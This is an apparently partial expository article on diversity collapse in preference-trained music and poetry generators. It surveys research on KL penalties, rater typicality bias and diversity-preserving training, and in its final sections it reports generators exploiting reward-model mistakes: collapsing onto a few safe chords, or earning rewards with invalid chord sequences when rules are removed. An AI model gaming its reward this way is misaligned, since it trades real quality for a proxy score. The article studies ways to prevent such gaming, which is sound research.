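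A weak penalty can turn a small difference in quality into a large difference in frequency. Suppose the reference model composes two tunes equally often, and one deserves a score 0.2 higher than the other. Listeners would prefer the better tune only 55% of the time. With a penalty weight of β = 0.05, the ideal generator composes it about 55 times as often as the other (exp(0.2/0.05) ≈ 55).

Equal scores don't solve the problem either. If two tunes with the same score start with probabilities of 9% and 1%, training multiplies both by the same factor, so the first remains nine times as common. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings, including a weak penalty or equal rewards, the generator that training aims for already produces a narrow range of outputs. Better optimization would only bring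 the real generator closer to that target. The paper's remedy, MARA, changes the target to cover several kinds of good output.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each output's reward by its current probability, so that a tune earns less as it becomes more common. The ideal generator then produces tunes in proportion to their original rewards. If the only two tunes have rewards of 2 and 1, it produces the first tune two thirds of the time and the second one third.

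Some loss of variety is desirable, because a generator that stops writing dull tunes will produce a narrower range. The loss is harmful when good tunes disappear too. An ordinary listening test can miss this, because a listener who hears one tune from each generator can't tell whether the next fifty will sound the same. A test for variety has to play several tunes from each generator.

### Raters' liking for the familiar

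Raters can make the narrowing worse by preferring conventional outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They treat the reward as the sum of true quality and a bonus for being probable under the reference model:

r(x) = true quality + α log p_ref(x)

Putting this into the formula for the ideal generator gives

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

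Any α above zero therefore exaggerates the reference model's tendencies. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, so if the reference model produces one of two equally good poems three times as often as the other, the trained model produces it nine times as often.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that raters had marked as equally correct. They measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under a large untuned language model. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, or about a 59% chance.

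Training can magnify this seemingly mild preference. Odds of 1.42 correspond to a score gap of 0.35. With β = 0.1, the ideal generator would multiply the probability of the more typical answer relative to the other by exp(0.35/0.1), or about 33.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a preference for better writing. The ratings also cover general answers rather than poetry or music, where a surprising line or chord may be part of the appeal.

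Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, because the reward correctly reflects what the raters chose.

### How alike machine-written poems are

Poems by today's chat models repeat themselves a lot. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write 1.1 million English poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. One used "quiet" in 66%, and 16.8% of poems by the Ministral models began with "in twilight's hush".

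Rhymes were repetitive too. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published poems. The different sizes of the collections probably exaggerate the gap, because 1% of a longer list includes more of the common pairs. But the models could still vary their rhymes, and even the one with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words. Matthews and Hamilton therefore call the models lazy and recommend making specific requests.

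They tested only chat versions, so we can't tell from their poems how much of the repetition came from preference training. Other studies disagree about this. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning preserved diversity while DPO reduced it. It also cites a study of one cliché, stories about a lighthouse and a man called Elias. That study traced the cliché to 3,053 stories in a model's post-training data, so a generator can evidently pick up a cliché directly from examples.

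*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that preference tuning increased the variety of words and sentence structures in creative writing but reduced both in computer programs. When the study accounted for output quality, models also covered a wider range of meanings after preference tuning than before any post-training. The disagreement between studies may come partly from what each one counts. A generator can use more varied words while telling the same story, and nonsense can add variety without making the output any better.

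### Rewarding variety

A developer can choose preference pairs that favour work that is both good and unusual. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates a group of responses to each prompt and measures how common each one is. It then trains the model to prefer a rare, high-quality response to a common, low-quality one. Stories became 74.6% more diverse than with standard training, while win rates stayed about the same.

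Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, instead change the training objective so that rare good stories count for more. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports that this made texts 23% more diverse and lowered their quality by 5%, as scored by a reward model based on Reddit votes.

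A third method scores a group of responses together. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) combine quality with a measure of diversity based on a determinant. For two responses with a similarity of s, the determinant of their similarity table is 1 − s². This gives 0.96 when the similarity is 0.2 but 0.19 for near copies with a similarity of 0.9, so the generator gains little from writing a good poem twice.

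The percentages may overstate these gains. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the openings and emotional arcs of stories still became uniform under training methods designed to preserve diversity. Measures of vocabulary or overall similarity can miss this. The musical equivalent would be a generator that varies its melodies but always builds to the same climax.

Users can also get more variety without retraining the model. *Verbalized Sampling* tests a prompt that requests five responses and their probabilities. The table shows the diversity and quality of the poems, averaged over several models.

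| Request | Measured diversity (%) | Quality, as graded by a language model (out of 100) | Diversity as rated by people (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One poem at a time | 11.4 | 61.9 | 1.90 |
| Five poems | 18.3 | 61.2 | 2.07 |
| Five poems with probabilities | 21.9 | 61.0 | 2.39 |

Much of the measured gain comes from asking for several poems at once, because the model writes each poem with the earlier ones in its context. Asking for probabilities as well may not always help. In a test on simple questions, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that GPT-4o, giving at most 100 answers, covered 93% of the target answers when asked only for many answers and 87% when also asked for probabilities.

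### Limiting the damage during training

According to Broukhim and colleagues, the KL penalty is the most common defence against exploiting a reward model's mistakes. But it penalizes every change from the reference model, good or bad, and it didn't stop Branwen's tunes from collapsing at either setting he tried.

Early stopping takes less computation than a full run, but the developer needs listeners' judgments to decide when to stop. Jonason and colleagues tested only the 200-step version on people, who might have preferred a version trained for 100 or 400 steps. A developer could save the generator at several points and have listeners compare the saved versions, playing them several pieces from each to check whether the pieces sound too similar.

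Fresh ratings can correct an outdated reward model, but only for mistakes that have already appeared. Branwen rated new tunes in every round, and later runs still collapsed.

Several rewards are harder to exploit than one if they detect different faults. In the *SMART* experiment, training on AudioBox's enjoyment score also raised its other three scores, for production quality, complexity and usefulness, so adding those three would probably have been a weak safeguard. For creative writing, *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) treats novelty and surprise as goals separate from diversity, since a set of poems can be varied without any of them being original.

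### Adversarial training for live accompaniment

Using several reward models can reduce the effect of one model's mistakes, but it may not preserve variety. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) built on ReaLchords, the system that improvises chords while someone plays a melody. They averaged the scores of eight networks that judge how well chords fit a melody. They also used a KL penalty, a bonus for less predictable choices, and rules against faults such as playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

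Averaging the scores of several networks did not stop the generator from settling on a few safe chords. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ between networks, but the networks may all have been correct in scoring a simple chord as fitting the melody. None of them measured whether the generator used the same chords for every other melody.

Wu and colleagues added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the generator's chords from those in existing music. The generator earns an extra reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the probability the discriminator assigns to a chord sequence coming from existing music. This reward rises from 0.11 when D is 0.1 to 2.3 when D is 0.9. If the generator overuses two chords, the discriminator learns to recognize the pattern, and the reward for it falls.

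If the discriminator improves too quickly, every sequence gets almost no reward and the generator won't learn which changes help. After a warm-up period, Wu and colleagues therefore trained the discriminator only when the extra reward had averaged more than 1 over the last three updates, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63.

The table gives results on melodies from the collections used in training and from one that was not. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity estimates the number of distinct patterns among the chord sequences.

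| | Harmony, familiar collections | Diversity, familiar collections | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Chords in the original music | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

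The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity on familiar collections and slightly improved harmony. On the new collection, it brought diversity close to that of the original music. When Wu and colleagues replaced PPO with a version of GRPO, the discriminator also raised diversity on familiar collections, from 16.9 to 26.6.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three unlabelled systems. They rated the new one significantly higher than ReaLchords for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. One complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". A musician who plays with a system for several minutes can notice repetition that they would miss when comparing two short clips.

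The rewards need careful balancing. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered the harmony score on familiar collections from 0.497 to 0.456, and removing the rules let the generator earn rewards with invalid chord sequences. The discriminator also rewards resemblance to existing music, as maximum likelihood does, so giving it too much weight could hold back a generator that was becoming better than its training set. Wu and colleagues trained their reward models on existing melodies and chords, so the method still needs testing with a reward model trained on listeners' preferences.
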